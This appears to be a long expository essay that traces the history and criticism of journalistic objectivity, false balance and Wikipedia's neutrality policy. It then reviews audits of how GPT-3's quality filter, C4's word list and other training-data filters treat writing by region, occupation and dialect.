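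A newspaper could leave its party for political reasons and still take sides. Kaplan (1997), in *The press and the American public sphere*, describes how Detroit's dailies left organised party politics between 1865 and 1920. In a passage that Washington Monthly reproduces, Kaplan recounts how Democratic papers abandoned their party in 1896 over its presidential candidate, William Jennings Bryan, and how *The New York Times* and the *Detroit Free Press* issued "declarations of independence". Adolph Ochs bought the *Times* that year and promised news "without fear or favor". The next paragraph of his statement committed the paper to sound money and low taxes, and he marched with his top editors in a parade for a breakaway Democratic ticket.

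Hirano and Snyder tested several of these explanations over the full century. They controlled for the population of each newspaper's county, the balance between the parties there, how much the county's vote swung, and the total amount of political coverage. Together these factors explained a noticeable part of the decline in partisanship, but not most of it. The spread of radio and television made no measurable difference. Their measures are rough, and better data on advertising revenue might explain more of the decline.

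### From habit to moral rule

Schudson's main objection to both the telegraph and the profit theories is that they might explain why reporters began to write in a certain way, but not why reporters came to feel obliged to write that way and to expect blame if they didn't. A common preference isn't necessarily a norm. Most people like ice cream, he writes, and nobody thinks less of those who don't. If impartial news was simply good business, publishers would have supplied it anyway, so profit doesn't explain why journalists made it a matter of right and wrong.

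He suggests that groups put their habits into words as moral rules at ceremonies that celebrate the group, when they want to set themselves apart from outsiders, when they have to train many newcomers at once, and when superiors need to control subordinates. American journalism met all four conditions by the 1920s. Reporters had acquired clubs, journalism schools and a craft of their own, including the interview, which hardly existed in 1865 and was standard by the First World War. Newsrooms had also grown too large for editors to supervise everyone in person.

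After the First World War, journalists who had only recently become independent of political parties also had to show that they were not press agents. Just before the war, a New York editor had sent publishers a list of 1,400 press agents and urged them to refuse the agents' material. During the war, Woodrow Wilson's government used publicity methods to sell the conflict to the public, and afterwards businesses and agencies hired people with the same skills. One critic counted nearly a thousand "bureaus of propaganda" in Washington by 1920.

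The war also damaged confidence in reporters' own judgement. In 1920, *A Test of the News*, by the journalists Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz, examined three years of reporting on the Russian Revolution in *The New York Times*. It compared the reports with events no longer in dispute, such as the Bolsheviks' survival in power. In the two years from November 1917, the paper had reported 91 times that the Bolshevik government was about to fall or had already fallen. Lippmann and Merz attributed this mainly to the hopes and fears of reporters and editors. In another work that year, Lippmann proposed a remedy borrowed from science, a "unity of method, rather than of aim". He accepted that reporters would have opinions, but wanted them to test evidence in a way that kept those opinions from deciding the result.

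Newspaper editors formed their first national association in 1922–23 and, at its opening convention, adopted a code with the rule that "news reports should be free from opinion or bias of any kind." In the 1930s, publishers used this rule to fight the new reporters' union, asking how a union member could be objective. Schudson sees the exceptions to the rule as further evidence that it was used to control reporters. Foreign correspondents, whom editors could not easily supervise, had more freedom to judge events for themselves, and sports reporters could openly support the local team.

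Schudson's argument is open to several objections. Stating a rule in moral terms can be good business, because readers and advertisers have more reason to trust a paper whose staff regard slanting the news as disgraceful. Kaplan found that George Booth, a Detroit publisher, used the language of impartiality and public service in the early 1900s, well before the editors' code. Schudson replies that a publisher's self-praise would not make reporters feel bound to be impartial. But employers play a large part in his own account, and they had partly economic reasons for wanting to discipline staff and resist a union. He also concedes that objectivity was already guiding daily work when the codes appeared, and that he cannot say which features of American life mattered most in preparing for it. *Profits, Legitimacy and Public Service*, Cronin's dissertation on New York's papers, finds that different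 standards developed at different speeds and names seven influences on them.

The economic evidence is strongest on why newspapers left the parties. It explains much less about why a reporter who slants a story feels guilty of misconduct, which is Schudson's subject. Much of the decline in partisan coverage came after 1920, as one would expect if the codes and journalism schools had an effect of their own. But Hirano and Snyder had no measure of what journalists believed, so the part of the decline they couldn't explain could have other causes.

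### Objectivity outside the United States

Journalists in other democracies developed different ideals. Schudson suggests that continental European reporters already thought highly of themselves as literary and political thinkers, so they had less need for a professional creed. They also had fewer press agents to distinguish themselves from, and their countries had no reform movement as hostile to political parties as the American Progressives.

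Hallin and Mancini (2003) give the best-known account of these differences. In their liberal model, found in Britain, Ireland and North America, commercial media dominate. In a second group of continental countries, commercial media coexist with outlets tied to political and social organisations, and the state is active within legal limits. In southern Europe, media and party politics overlap heavily and the state intervenes more. This helps explain why open political allegiance in a newspaper seems normal in Rome but needs justification in Chicago.

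Journalists in different countries understand objectivity differently. *Subjective objectivity* (Donsbach and Klett, 1993) found very different views of it among news journalists in Germany, Britain, Italy and the United States, according to Hanitzsch and colleagues. Schudson reports from Wolfgang Donsbach's survey that only a sixth of American journalists whose main job was reporting or editing also spent time writing commentary, compared with over 60% of Germans and about half of Britons and Italians. American newspapers separate fact from opinion partly by assigning them to different people, but German reporters who write both can't rely on that division.

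A more recent survey makes the United States look less exceptional. In *Journalistic Epistemologies*, Arroyave, Vos and colleagues report how strongly journalists in 75 countries agreed that reporting can represent objective reality, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The international average was 3.67. Americans averaged 3.82, Britons 3.68 and Germans 3.55, while Albanians and Moldovans averaged above 4.2 and Ukrainians 2.15. Americans were also more inclined than Germans to say that it is impossible to withhold personal beliefs. Belief that objectivity is attainable is therefore widespread. The working rules built on that belief, above all the division between reporters and opinion writers, seem more particular to American newspapers.

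The rule can vary even within a country. In Britain, the Communications Act 2003 requires television and radio news to show "due" impartiality, meaning impartiality suited to the subject and the programme, so broadcasters need not give every view equal time. The regulator Ofcom can punish those that break the rule. British newspapers have no such duty, and many openly support a party. The United States once had a looser rule for broadcasters, the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 required stations to air contrasting views on controversial public issues. The Federal Communications Commission abolished it in 1987. Since then, balance in American news has depended on professional custom and what owners want.

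### Whether the norm is worth keeping

American journalists have argued about objectivity almost since they adopted it. Within a decade of the editors' code, many were calling for "interpretive" reporting because bare facts left readers confused. The current dispute is harsher and concerns whose judgement counts as neutral.

Jay Rosen, a press critic at New York University, calls journalists' professional stance of neutrality "the view from nowhere", a phrase he took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He thinks journalists who place themselves midway between two parties are asking to be trusted because they have no view of their own, and that they would earn more trust by stating their perspective and showing their evidence. Lewis Raven Wallace, a transgender reporter, lost a job at the public radio programme *Marketplace* in 2017 after declaring objectivity dead in a post. Wallace argued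 that nobody should have to be neutral about their own humanity, and that the objectivity rule had long served to keep marginalised people out of newsrooms.

Wesley Lowery, who had covered police killings for *The Washington Post*, made a related case in *The New York Times* in 2020. He wrote that mostly white editors had treated their own assumptions as neutral and had tailored coverage to avoid upsetting white readers. Phrases such as "officer-involved shooting" sounded impartial but hid who had shot whom. Lowery still wanted reporters to be fair and factual, and he asked them to say plainly what the facts showed.

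Some leaders in the profession share some of this criticism. Leonard Downie, a former executive editor of the *Post*, and Andrew Heyward, a former president of CBS News, interviewed more than 75 news leaders and other journalists for *Beyond Objectivity* (2023). Many of them considered the word "objectivity" outdated or associated it with false balance, which treats weak claims as equal to strong ones. The report advised newsrooms to work out their own core values, hire more diverse staff and be open about how they report, with accuracy as the foundation.

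Martin Baron, a later executive editor of the *Post*, answered in the same paper that year. He argued that people expect judges, doctors and scientists to be objective without assuming that they have no opinions. Baron returned to Lippmann's idea of objectivity as a method that guards against the reporter's prejudices. On this understanding, objectivity is incompatible with false balance, because an honest inquiry may find that one side is wrong. Baron wanted reporters to approach a story with an open mind and then state what they had found without hedging.

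Baron and Lowery use different vocabulary, but both want reporters to state well-supported conclusions. They disagree about how to handle convictions that a reporter already holds. Baron wants training and editing to restrain those convictions. The critics reply that the people who train and edit reporters have convictions too, and that these are harder to see when most of the newsroom shares them. Gaye Tuchman, a sociologist who watched reporters at work, had already described objectivity in 1972 as a ritual that protects them from criticism.

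Schudson defends the norm more modestly. In *Reluctant Stewards* (2013), he accepts that journalists have a professional duty to be nonpartisan, accurate and fair-minded, but grants that they sometimes serve the public in ways this duty does not cover. In WFIU's *Media Scholar Michael Schudson* (2019), he said that he constantly met journalists "deeply committed to objectivity" and that newsrooms still trained recruits mainly toward it.

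Managers still issue rules about balance. When Bari Weiss became editor-in-chief of CBS News in October 2025, she sent the staff principles that included equal scrutiny of both American parties and room for a wide range of views. Critics of false balance would ask what equal scrutiny means in a week when one party has done more to deserve it.

In the survey by Arroyave and colleagues, American journalists averaged 2.75 on whether journalists should make their own standpoint transparent, below the middle of the scale and well below the international average of 3.33. This suggests that Rosen's remedy has limited support in the newsrooms he was addressing. But they averaged 4.39 on whether journalists should warn audiences when a source's claim is untruthful. Most of them evidently do not think that keeping their own views out of a story obliges them to repeat a falsehood without comment.

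## How reporters and Wikipedia editors decide whom to trust

Before reporters can warn readers that a claim is false, they have to find out that it is, usually before a deadline and sometimes without access to the evidence. Tuchman (1972), in *A objectividade como ritual estratégico*, the Portuguese edition of "Objectivity as Strategic Ritual", describes what reporters do when they can't find out. Tuchman's two years of research included time as an observer at a metropolitan daily newspaper. Journalists there worried about missing deadlines, provoking libel suits and angering their editors, and they had a small set of routines that let them call a story objective.

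### Five routines for an objective story

Reporters' best-known practice is to print conflicting claims. In Tuchman's example, a senator says that the Soviet Union has overtaken the United States in developing a certain missile. The reporter can't check this before the paper goes to press and may never be able to. But the senator certainly said it, and journalists treat "the senator said A" as a fact even if A is false. To avoid seeming to favour the senator, the reporter asks the defence secretary, who denies the claim, and prints both statements. Over the next few days, a committee chairman, the leader of a peace group and a presidential spokesman add their own claims. Readers now have five people's claims and no way to test them. Journalists said this left readers free to decide, but Tuchman thought it encouraged them to believe whoever they already agreed with.

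Reporters also add supporting evidence. One editor accepted an obituary's description of a man as an exceptional musician because it mentioned that he had played with the bandleader John Philip Sousa. When another article referred to "communist propaganda" at a particular place, a reporter complained that it should have listed the titles on display. Tuchman remarks that Marx's *Capital* would have been enough, because people associate the book with communism rather than economic theory. What counts as evidence therefore depends on what journalists already take for granted. They have to take a good deal for granted, since a reporter who doubted everything would have to write that a man and his "alleged wife" gave a party at their "supposed home".

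Reporters can express their own opinions by quoting people who share them, even though quotation marks are meant to keep those opinions out. Tuchman watched a reporter cover a rally against the military draft for editors who disapproved of the rally. The reporter sympathised with the protesters and quoted phrases from their speeches, including one that called the rally surprisingly successful. He agreed with everything he quoted, and the editors praised the story. On another occasion, a reporter who thought a federal prosecutor had been rude kept questioning a priest until the priest used the word "rude".

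Reporters found it harder to defend the order of facts. A news story is supposed to present facts from most to least important, but the reporter alone is responsible for choosing the opening. The reporter at the rally began with the size of the crowd and the number of draft cards torn up. He thought a rival paper was biased for beginning with a violent incident, but each paper could say that it had put the most important fact first.

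Newspapers label some articles "news analysis" to separate interpretation from ordinary reporting. Tuchman asked journalists how the two differed, and they found it the hardest question in her research. One editor talked for ten minutes before saying that analysis contained value judgements, and still couldn't say how many undocumented judgements required the label.

Tuchman calls these routines rituals because they have little or no direct connection to the goal they are supposed to serve. A reporter who follows them can answer a critic by pointing to the quotation marks, but this doesn't establish that the story is true. Her few closely observed cases show that the routines can fail, but not how often they do. The routines also have some value that she plays down, because an attributed quotation commits a named person to a statement that other people can later check.

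Newsrooms don't always follow the routines either. *The Clinton Crisis and the Press* (Project for Excellence in Journalism, 1998) reports that when the scandal over Bill Clinton's relationship with Monica Lewinsky broke that year, reporters regularly mixed fact with opinion and speculation, even on front pages. Text from a respected newspaper therefore may not follow the paper's own code of ethics.

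### Why reporters turn to officials

The journalists in Tuchman's study didn't trust all sources equally. They assumed that most people had interests to protect and had to prove themselves reliable over time. People in positions such as committee chair had interests too, but journalists expected them to know more and therefore to be more accurate. Journalists also relied on their own sense of how institutions behave. In 1968 an editor cut a political writer's statement that President Lyndon Johnson was getting scared in the New Hampshire primary, reasoning that a president in control of his party had nothing to fear from a little-known senator. The writer had bet that Johnson would not be a candidate that November, and Johnson withdrew at the end of March.

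In his 1973 book *Reporters and Officials*, Leon Sigal measured how much reporters relied on officials. He sampled front-page stories from 1949 to 1969 in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* and recorded where their information came from. Federal officials made up 46.5% of the sources, and government officials of all kinds, including foreign, state and local ones, made up about 78%. Americans outside government accounted for 14.4%. Most of the information reached reporters through routine channels such as press conferences, press releases and official proceedings.

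Those two newspapers have large Washington staffs, and their front pages favour national politics, so Sigal's figures may overstate the habit elsewhere. The University of Oregon's *Introduction to US Politics*, a course page, reproduces another count of front-page sources. Government sources accounted for 55% overall, 60% in wire service stories, 54% in stories by *Times* and *Post* staff, and 48% in stories by local newspapers' staff. The local papers used federal officials half as often as the *Times* and *Post* did, but made up much of the difference with state and local officials. Neither count can show that reporters believed these officials, since a story may quote an official in order to contradict him.

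Herbert Gans, another sociologist, watched journalists choose stories at two television networks and two news magazines. *Deciding What's News* (Gans, 1979) explains their dependence on officials mainly by efficiency. Busy reporters prefer sources who have been useful before, can supply a lot of material quickly and need little checking, and government offices employ people to be such sources. In a preface to the 2004 edition, based on impressions and conversations rather than a new study, Gans wrote that this dependence had hardly changed and that it resulted in "top-down" news. He thought journalists seemed more conservative than before mainly because conservatives now held more of the offices that reporters called.

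A later study by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, fits this explanation. It covered about 2,200 political articles in the *Times* and *Post* from May and June 2018, when Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. The *Post* quoted 1,403 Republicans and 615 Democrats. But the group selected articles that mentioned an official in the headline or opening paragraph, which would raise the share of whichever party was in power.

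Robert Lichter, Stanley Rothman and Linda Lichter disagreed with Gans about what drives journalists' choices. In *The Media Elite* (1986), they reported that journalists at leading American outlets held mostly liberal views, and argued that these views affected which sources the journalists considered reliable. Gans answered that a survey of journalists' opinions can't establish what they put in the news. Both explanations could be partly right, because a reporter who has to call an official still chooses among outside experts.

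*Policing the Crisis*, a 1978 book by Stuart Hall and his colleagues on British coverage of street robbery, argues that reporters favour the powerful because they follow the rules of their profession. Reporters who want authoritative, impartial statements go first to police, judges and politicians, whom the book calls "primary definers". Anyone who speaks later has to respond to these officials' description of the problem. In 1972 newspapers adopted the American word "mugging" and were soon reporting a new crime wave, which was also how officials described it. A critic could say that sentences for mugging were too long, but would struggle to get a hearing for the view that there was no new crime at all.

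The sociologist Philip Schlesinger objected in 1990 that officials often disagree, leak against each other and compete for attention, and that groups outside government can gain influence over time. *Policing the Crisis* follows one case in which officials largely succeeded in defining a problem, so it can't show how often they try and fail.

In 1990, the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed the indexing hypothesis, which holds that reporters adjust the range of opinion in the news to the range among officials who can affect the decision at issue. He tested this on *The New York Times*'s coverage of American aid to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, in the mid-1980s. Opposition to the aid was prominent in the paper while Congress resisted it and faded when Congress gave way, although polls still showed that most Americans opposed the aid. Scott Althaus later studied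 television news before and during the 1991 Gulf War and found more criticism from journalists and people outside the American government than the hypothesis predicts, so officials may set the usual range of debate without fully controlling it.

Daniel Hallin's 1986 book on the Vietnam War, *The "Uncensored War"*, divides news into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists endorse shared values and feel no need to present an opposing view. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, they report both sides. In the sphere of deviance, they ignore or ridicule views that they think respectable people reject. Hallin found that television news mostly supported the war before the Tet offensive of 1968, and gave critics more room as political leaders became divided. The journalist Peter Braestrup had argued in *Big Story* that reporters wrongly presented Tet as an American defeat, which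 would give them a larger role in turning public opinion against the war. Hallin's longer timeline makes it harder to see reporters as the main cause of that change.

The spheres are difficult to test because a view is usually assigned to one of them according to how journalists treat it. They do show that the rule of balance applies only to some questions. A language model that had learned this rule would give both sides of a tax dispute but not of whether slavery was wrong. The hard cases would be those where journalists disagreed about whether a question was still open.

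### False balance in climate news

Climate change became such a case. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined coverage from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers: *The Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. They found 3,543 news stories that mentioned global warming and sampled 636, leaving out editorials and letters. For the 340 stories they coded on whether humans contributed to warming, the results were:

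| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 52.65% |
| Both views, with emphasis on the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Emphasis on doubt about the human contribution | 6.18% |
| The human contribution only | 5.88% |

Scientists already largely agreed that humans were contributing to global warming, so Boykoff and Boykoff considered the balanced stories misleading. The often-quoted 53% refers to about 179 balanced stories, or 28% of the whole sample. Most coverage in 1988 and 1989 had emphasised human causes. Balance became common from 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptics gained prominence. Around the same time, government officials replaced scientists as the most cited sources. This change fits Bennett's account as well as it fits a simple habit of quoting two sides.

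Boykoff and Boykoff also classified 78.2% of 367 stories as balanced about what governments should do, and treated this as a departure from scientific opinion. The Inkstain blog post *boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a real problem but criticises the paper for confusing what the science says with what ought to be done. The criticism is fair. Physics can establish that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but choosing between compulsory and voluntary emissions cuts also involves costs and political values, so reporters have good reason to cover several positions.

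The pattern then faded quickly. In Maxwell Boykoff's follow-up, *Flogging a dead norm*, American newspapers still departed significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, but less so in 2005 and 2006. British newspapers showed no major departure throughout. *Beyond false balance* (Brüggemann and Engesser, 2017) reports that the share of balanced stories in the American papers fell from over a third in 2003 to about 3% in 2006.

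Brüggemann and Engesser's study covered 936 articles from 2011 and 2012 in Germany, India, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Only 2–4% challenged any one of four basic statements about climate change, such as that humans are the main cause. Yet almost a fifth mentioned or quoted people who rejected the consensus, and more than 69% of those articles presented them negatively, for instance by pointing out that they lacked expertise. Journalists who agreed with such people tended to make the argument themselves rather than quote them, although only 11 articles presented them favourably. So by 2011, writers who quoted a climate sceptic were more often disagreeing with the sceptic than staying neutral.

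*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined climate coverage in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries between 2005 and 2019. Of 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% represented the science accurately, 150 (5.6%) gave false balance and 113 played down or denied the human role. The accurate share fell to 82% in 2010, after the release of hacked emails between climate scientists, and reached 96% in 2015. It ranged by newspaper from 71% at Canada's conservative *National Post* to 97% at the *Toronto Star*.

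These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2004. McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, whose writers have no duty to be balanced, and their American sample included *USA Today* instead of the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. But these differences can't easily explain such a large decline, and the separate count for 2003 to 2006 also shows a decline. Journalists kept the general rule of balance but stopped applying it to a question they now regarded as settled. What a model could learn about balance from newspapers therefore depends partly on when the articles were published.

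### Neutrality as written policy

Wikipedia's editors address false balance in their neutral point of view policy, which dates from 2001, the encyclopedia's first year. Under this policy, editors should describe disputes without taking part in them. They shouldn't present a contested opinion as fact or an uncontested fact as somebody's opinion.

Under Wikipedia's rule of due weight, editors give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, however many editors or members of the public hold it. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't treat a flat Earth as one side of a debate. An American reporter in 1995 could satisfy the norm of balance by quoting one scientist and one sceptic, but a Wikipedia editor who gave them equal space would break the due-weight rule.

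The policy therefore depends heavily on which sources count as reliable. Most editors are volunteers writing under pseudonyms, and they can't ask readers to trust their expertise. Instead, they must cite a published source for anything that someone is likely to challenge, and they may not add their own research. For years the policy on sourcing described the standard for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth". Editors look for publishers with a reputation for checking facts and correcting errors. They generally accept news reports from established outlets, but use opinion columns mainly as evidence of what the columnist thinks.

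When Wikipedia editors repeatedly disagree about an outlet, they debate it on a public noticeboard. An uninvolved editor may then judge the outcome, considering the arguments as well as the number of people on each side. A public list records the results, rating sources from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should normally avoid the source altogether. In 2017 editors decided to stop using the *Daily Mail* in most cases because of its record on accuracy. A few years earlier, a *Mail* article might have entered WebText through Reddit links, but the 2017 decision would have kept most new *Mail* articles out of a reference set built from Wikipedia's citations.

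Wikipedia's written policy is to prefer scholarly and other secondary sources, but Heather Ford and colleagues found in 2013 that editors often cited primary data and material from non-traditional publishers, and that these citations tended to stay in articles.

Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza examined nearly 30 million citations in the English Wikipedia, almost a third of them to news media. They found a moderate but systematic preference for outlets that outside ratings classed as liberal, even after accounting for ratings of factual reliability. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared the political slant of matching articles in Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica*, based on phrases more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats, though the difference in bias was smaller when editors had revised an article many times.

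Larry Sanger, who helped found Wikipedia, is the most prominent critic to accuse it of slant. In 2020 he wrote that the encyclopedia had abandoned neutrality, and he has since criticised its source list for excluding conservative outlets. Defenders reply that the neutrality policy never required a midpoint between political parties. If conservative outlets publish more false stories, careful editors will cite them less. Editors have also deprecated left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats.

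That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain Yang and Colavizza's finding that the preference remained among outlets with similar reliability ratings. The ratings are human judgements and may be too coarse to capture real differences. The process is also somewhat circular, because editors treat frequent use by other reliable sources as evidence that a source is reliable. A group of outlets could therefore keep its standing partly because its members cite each other.

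Wikipedia editors have come to interpret the site's neutrality policy differently, even where its wording is unchanged. Sverrir Steinsson traced how articles on fringe subjects moved from fairly sympathetic accounts towards open rejection. Editors who took neutrality to mean equal respect for each side lost disputes, and many left or were forced out. Those who remained took it to mean following mainstream sources. Newspapers made a similar change in their climate coverage without Wikipedia's written rules.

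### What the routines leave on the page

Reporters and Wikipedia editors follow conventions that are recognisable in their text. *Journalistic objectivity*, a University of Vermont lecture outline, describes reporters as presenting two sides and rarely more, focusing on easily known details, and treating quotations and official statements as facts. Under Wikipedia's style guide, editors should avoid "I" and "we" and prefer "said" to verbs such as "claimed" or "revealed", which imply a judgement about whether the speaker is right.

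| Routine | Marks in the text | What the marks leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting claims | Paired quotations; "but", "denied", "opponents" | Whether either claim is true, or the writer is dismissing one |
| Supporting evidence | Names, dates, titles, figures | Whether the details support the description |
| Quotation marks | "Said" and "according to"; no "I" outside quotations | Whether the writer chose the quotation to express a personal view |
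| Ordering of facts | Who, what, when and where in the opening sentence | Why the writer put that fact first |
| Labelled analysis | The word "analysis" near the headline | Whether unlabelled articles contain fewer judgements |
| Reliance on officials | Job titles and names of institutions | Whether anyone checked the official's statement |
| Wikipedia's neutral wording | Third person; "said" instead of "claimed" | Whether the space for each view matches the sources |
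| Wikipedia's sourcing | Reference numbers and publishers' names | Whether the cited page supports the sentence |

The way word-based quality classifiers work suggests that they can learn many of these marks but can't detect whether anyone checked the facts. GPT-3's filter ignored word order, so it could not connect a quotation with its speaker or determine which fact came first. If one reporter phoned the council about the cost of repairing the swimming pool and another invented the figure, they could write the same sentence, and the filter would give both the same score. This limitation would also explain why Gururangan and colleagues' copy of the filter failed to separate reliable from unreliable news.

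## Audits of whose writing and dialect the filters keep

To find out what a filter favors when it can't check facts, researchers run it on texts whose authors or origins they know and compare the scores. Gururangan and colleagues chose American high school newspapers because they could link each school's articles to the wealth, education and politics of the surrounding area. Later audits looked at website owners and at speakers of African American Language.

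### High school newspapers and GPT-3's filter

The researchers collected articles from school newspapers that used the same website template. After dropping schools with fewer than 100 articles, they had 910,000 articles from 1,410 high schools, published between 2010 and 2019. The writers were all students doing roughly the same kind of work, but their circumstances varied widely. The sample isn't random, since it includes only schools that had a working website and chose that template. It probably leaves out the poorest schools and rich ones that run their own sites.

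For each of 968 schools with enough background data, Gururangan and colleagues averaged the scores that their copy of GPT-3's filter gave its articles. They then used regression to estimate how a school's average changes with one feature when the others stay the same. An appendix repeats the analysis with extra features. Asterisks in the table mark results that chance alone would rarely produce.

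| Feature | Main analysis | With students' race added | With Republican vote share added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share of county (none to all) | −0.069* | −0.073* | −0.021 |
| Adults with a college degree (none to all) | +0.059* | +0.049* | +0.067* |
| Each doubling of home values | +0.010* | +0.007 | +0.003 |
| Each doubling of school size | +0.006* | +0.005* | +0.006* |
| Public school | +0.015* | +0.020* | +0.017* |
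| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and schools in wholly rural counties averaged about 0.07 lower than those in wholly urban ones. The effect of education held up in all three versions of the analysis, but the effect of home values disappeared when the researchers added either race or votes. The rural effect also faded when they added Republican vote share, which predicted lower scores. Rural counties tend to vote Republican, so the two effects are hard to separate in these data. The researchers kept their main analysis because they thought wealth and geography were more likely than parents' politics to affect how students write.

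All these features together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. In the separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, topic, length and pronouns explained 34% of the variation between articles. Pieces about national politics scored much higher, and those using "I" and "you" slightly lower. Pieces about sport scored 25 points above pieces about food, and each doubling of length added nine points. The comparison of schools did not control for topic, so part of the gap could arise because students at large urban schools write more about elections and less about school dances.

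A small gap in scores can still matter. In an invented example, one school is in a wholly rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs $150,000. Another is in a wholly urban county where the figures are 55% and $600,000. The main analysis predicts a gap of about 11 points between them, made up of 6.9 for location, 2.4 for education and 2.0 for home values. Suppose that an article from the first school scores 0.25 and one from the second scores 0.36. Under GPT-3's keep rule, their chances of entering the training text are:

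(2 − 0.25)<sup>−9</sup> = 0.65% and (2 − 0.36)<sup>−9</sup> = 1.17%

The 11-point gap makes the second article 1.8 times as likely to be kept, although the filter would almost certainly discard both.

Differences between individual articles can be far larger. Gururangan and colleagues print a cheerful question-and-answer profile of a graduating senior that scored 0.001 and a report on football player Colin Kaepernick's advertising deal with Nike that scored 0.99. The same rule would keep the profile 0.2% of the time and the report 91% of the time. Any school, wherever it was, would get some articles through if it covered national news in this style.

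### Comparison with human judgements of quality

The researchers also checked whether the filter agreed with people's judgements of good writing. For news, they used it to score 9,900 articles from outlets that a media-rating site considered factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it considered unreliable. The scores did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.085), though a sample this large would very likely have revealed a large difference. An article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93.

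OpenAI's reference set contained a great deal of established journalism, yet the filter trained on it did not score reliable outlets higher than unreliable ones that write in a similar way. If GPT-3 treated *The New York Times* as more authoritative than a conspiracy site, it probably learned to do so from descriptions of the two in its training text, or from how often each appeared, rather than from this filter's scores.

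In another test, the researchers scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades and depended much more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while those on whether to travel with a guided group averaged 0.05. The travel essays tend to draw on personal experience, and GPT-3's filter also gave lower scores to first-person writing in the school newspapers. But a gap of 0.69 is far too big for pronouns to explain, so the vocabulary of products and advertising must have played a large part.

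Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, nonfiction and novels scored well, while poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction. The filter's scores did not match the judgments of prize juries, examiners or fact-checkers, which shows that a high score meant something narrower than "good writing". The mismatch does not prove the filter wrong, because all three groups have biases of their own, as Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge.

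### Website owners and their occupations

School newspapers are a small part of the web. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They used software to extract from these descriptions each site's subject, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, the owner's occupation and the country. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site.

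Four of the ten were programs that detect whether a page is in English. The other six were quality filters: four classifiers with different reference sets, a set of simple rules, and a program that scores text by how well a small model trained on Wikipedia predicts it. To compare the classifiers fairly, the researchers checked which sites would remain if each program kept only its top-scoring 10% of pages. A filter with no preference among subjects would then keep about 10% of the pages on each subject.

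The copy of GPT-3's classifier kept 27% of pages from news and media sites. A classifier trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to kept 32%, and one trained on pages cited by Wikipedia kept 28%. All three kept news at the highest rate of the 50 subjects. For a classifier trained only on Wikipedia articles, news was not among the five subjects kept at the highest rates, and universities, film and music ranked above it. The preference for news therefore seems to come from reference sets that contain many news pages, and training on encyclopedia articles alone does not reproduce it. These results cover only subject matter and do not measure whether a site reports both sides.

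Lucy and colleagues found that every filter favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. The simple rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Many organisations' pages were short, repetitive or full of product names. Even among sites on the same subject, all but one of the filters were more likely to remove an organisation's page. The exception was the classifier trained on Wikipedia's citations, the reference set most directly shaped by editors' trust in publishers.

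A personal style could still be a disadvantage. The three classifiers that favoured news put 16% to 21% of pages from a group of personal blogs in their lowest-scoring tenth. Individuals did better than companies overall because many company pages were worse, not because the filters favoured informal writing.

Occupation had a similar effect. GPT-3's classifier kept 38% of pages from sites whose owners called themselves correspondents, and it put 33% of pages from self-described home inspectors in its bottom tenth. Across the classifiers, people in less prestigious jobs lost slightly more of their pages than people in more prestigious ones. In a regression, though, subject usually affected quality scores more than geography or the type of owner did, so home inspectors' pages probably scored badly because they were about houses.

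One of the English detectors was 2.4 times as likely to remove English pages linked to Eastern Asia as those linked to Northern Europe. Some of the Eastern Asian pages included a translation, and others contained local names that the detector did not recognise as English. The detector's scores were not significantly related to a country's economic output.

Lucy and colleagues did not study race or gender, because few website owners state theirs and software often guesses wrong. Their audit therefore can't show whether filters remove more pages by Black writers than by white writers with similar sites. Researchers who have tried to answer this have mostly used dialect as a rough substitute for race, beginning with studies of filters designed to remove offensive text.

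### Word lists and other harm filters

C4 is a collection of English web pages that Google's researchers made from a 2019 crawl. They deleted every page that contained any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without this step to see what it had removed. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text, as long pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

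When the researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary, only 31% were in groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless.

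To measure dialect, Dodge and colleagues used a program that had learned from 60 million tweets which words are typical of areas with many Black, Hispanic or white residents. It assigned each page to its most likely variety of English:

| Variety assigned by the detector | Share of pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American Language | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
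| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

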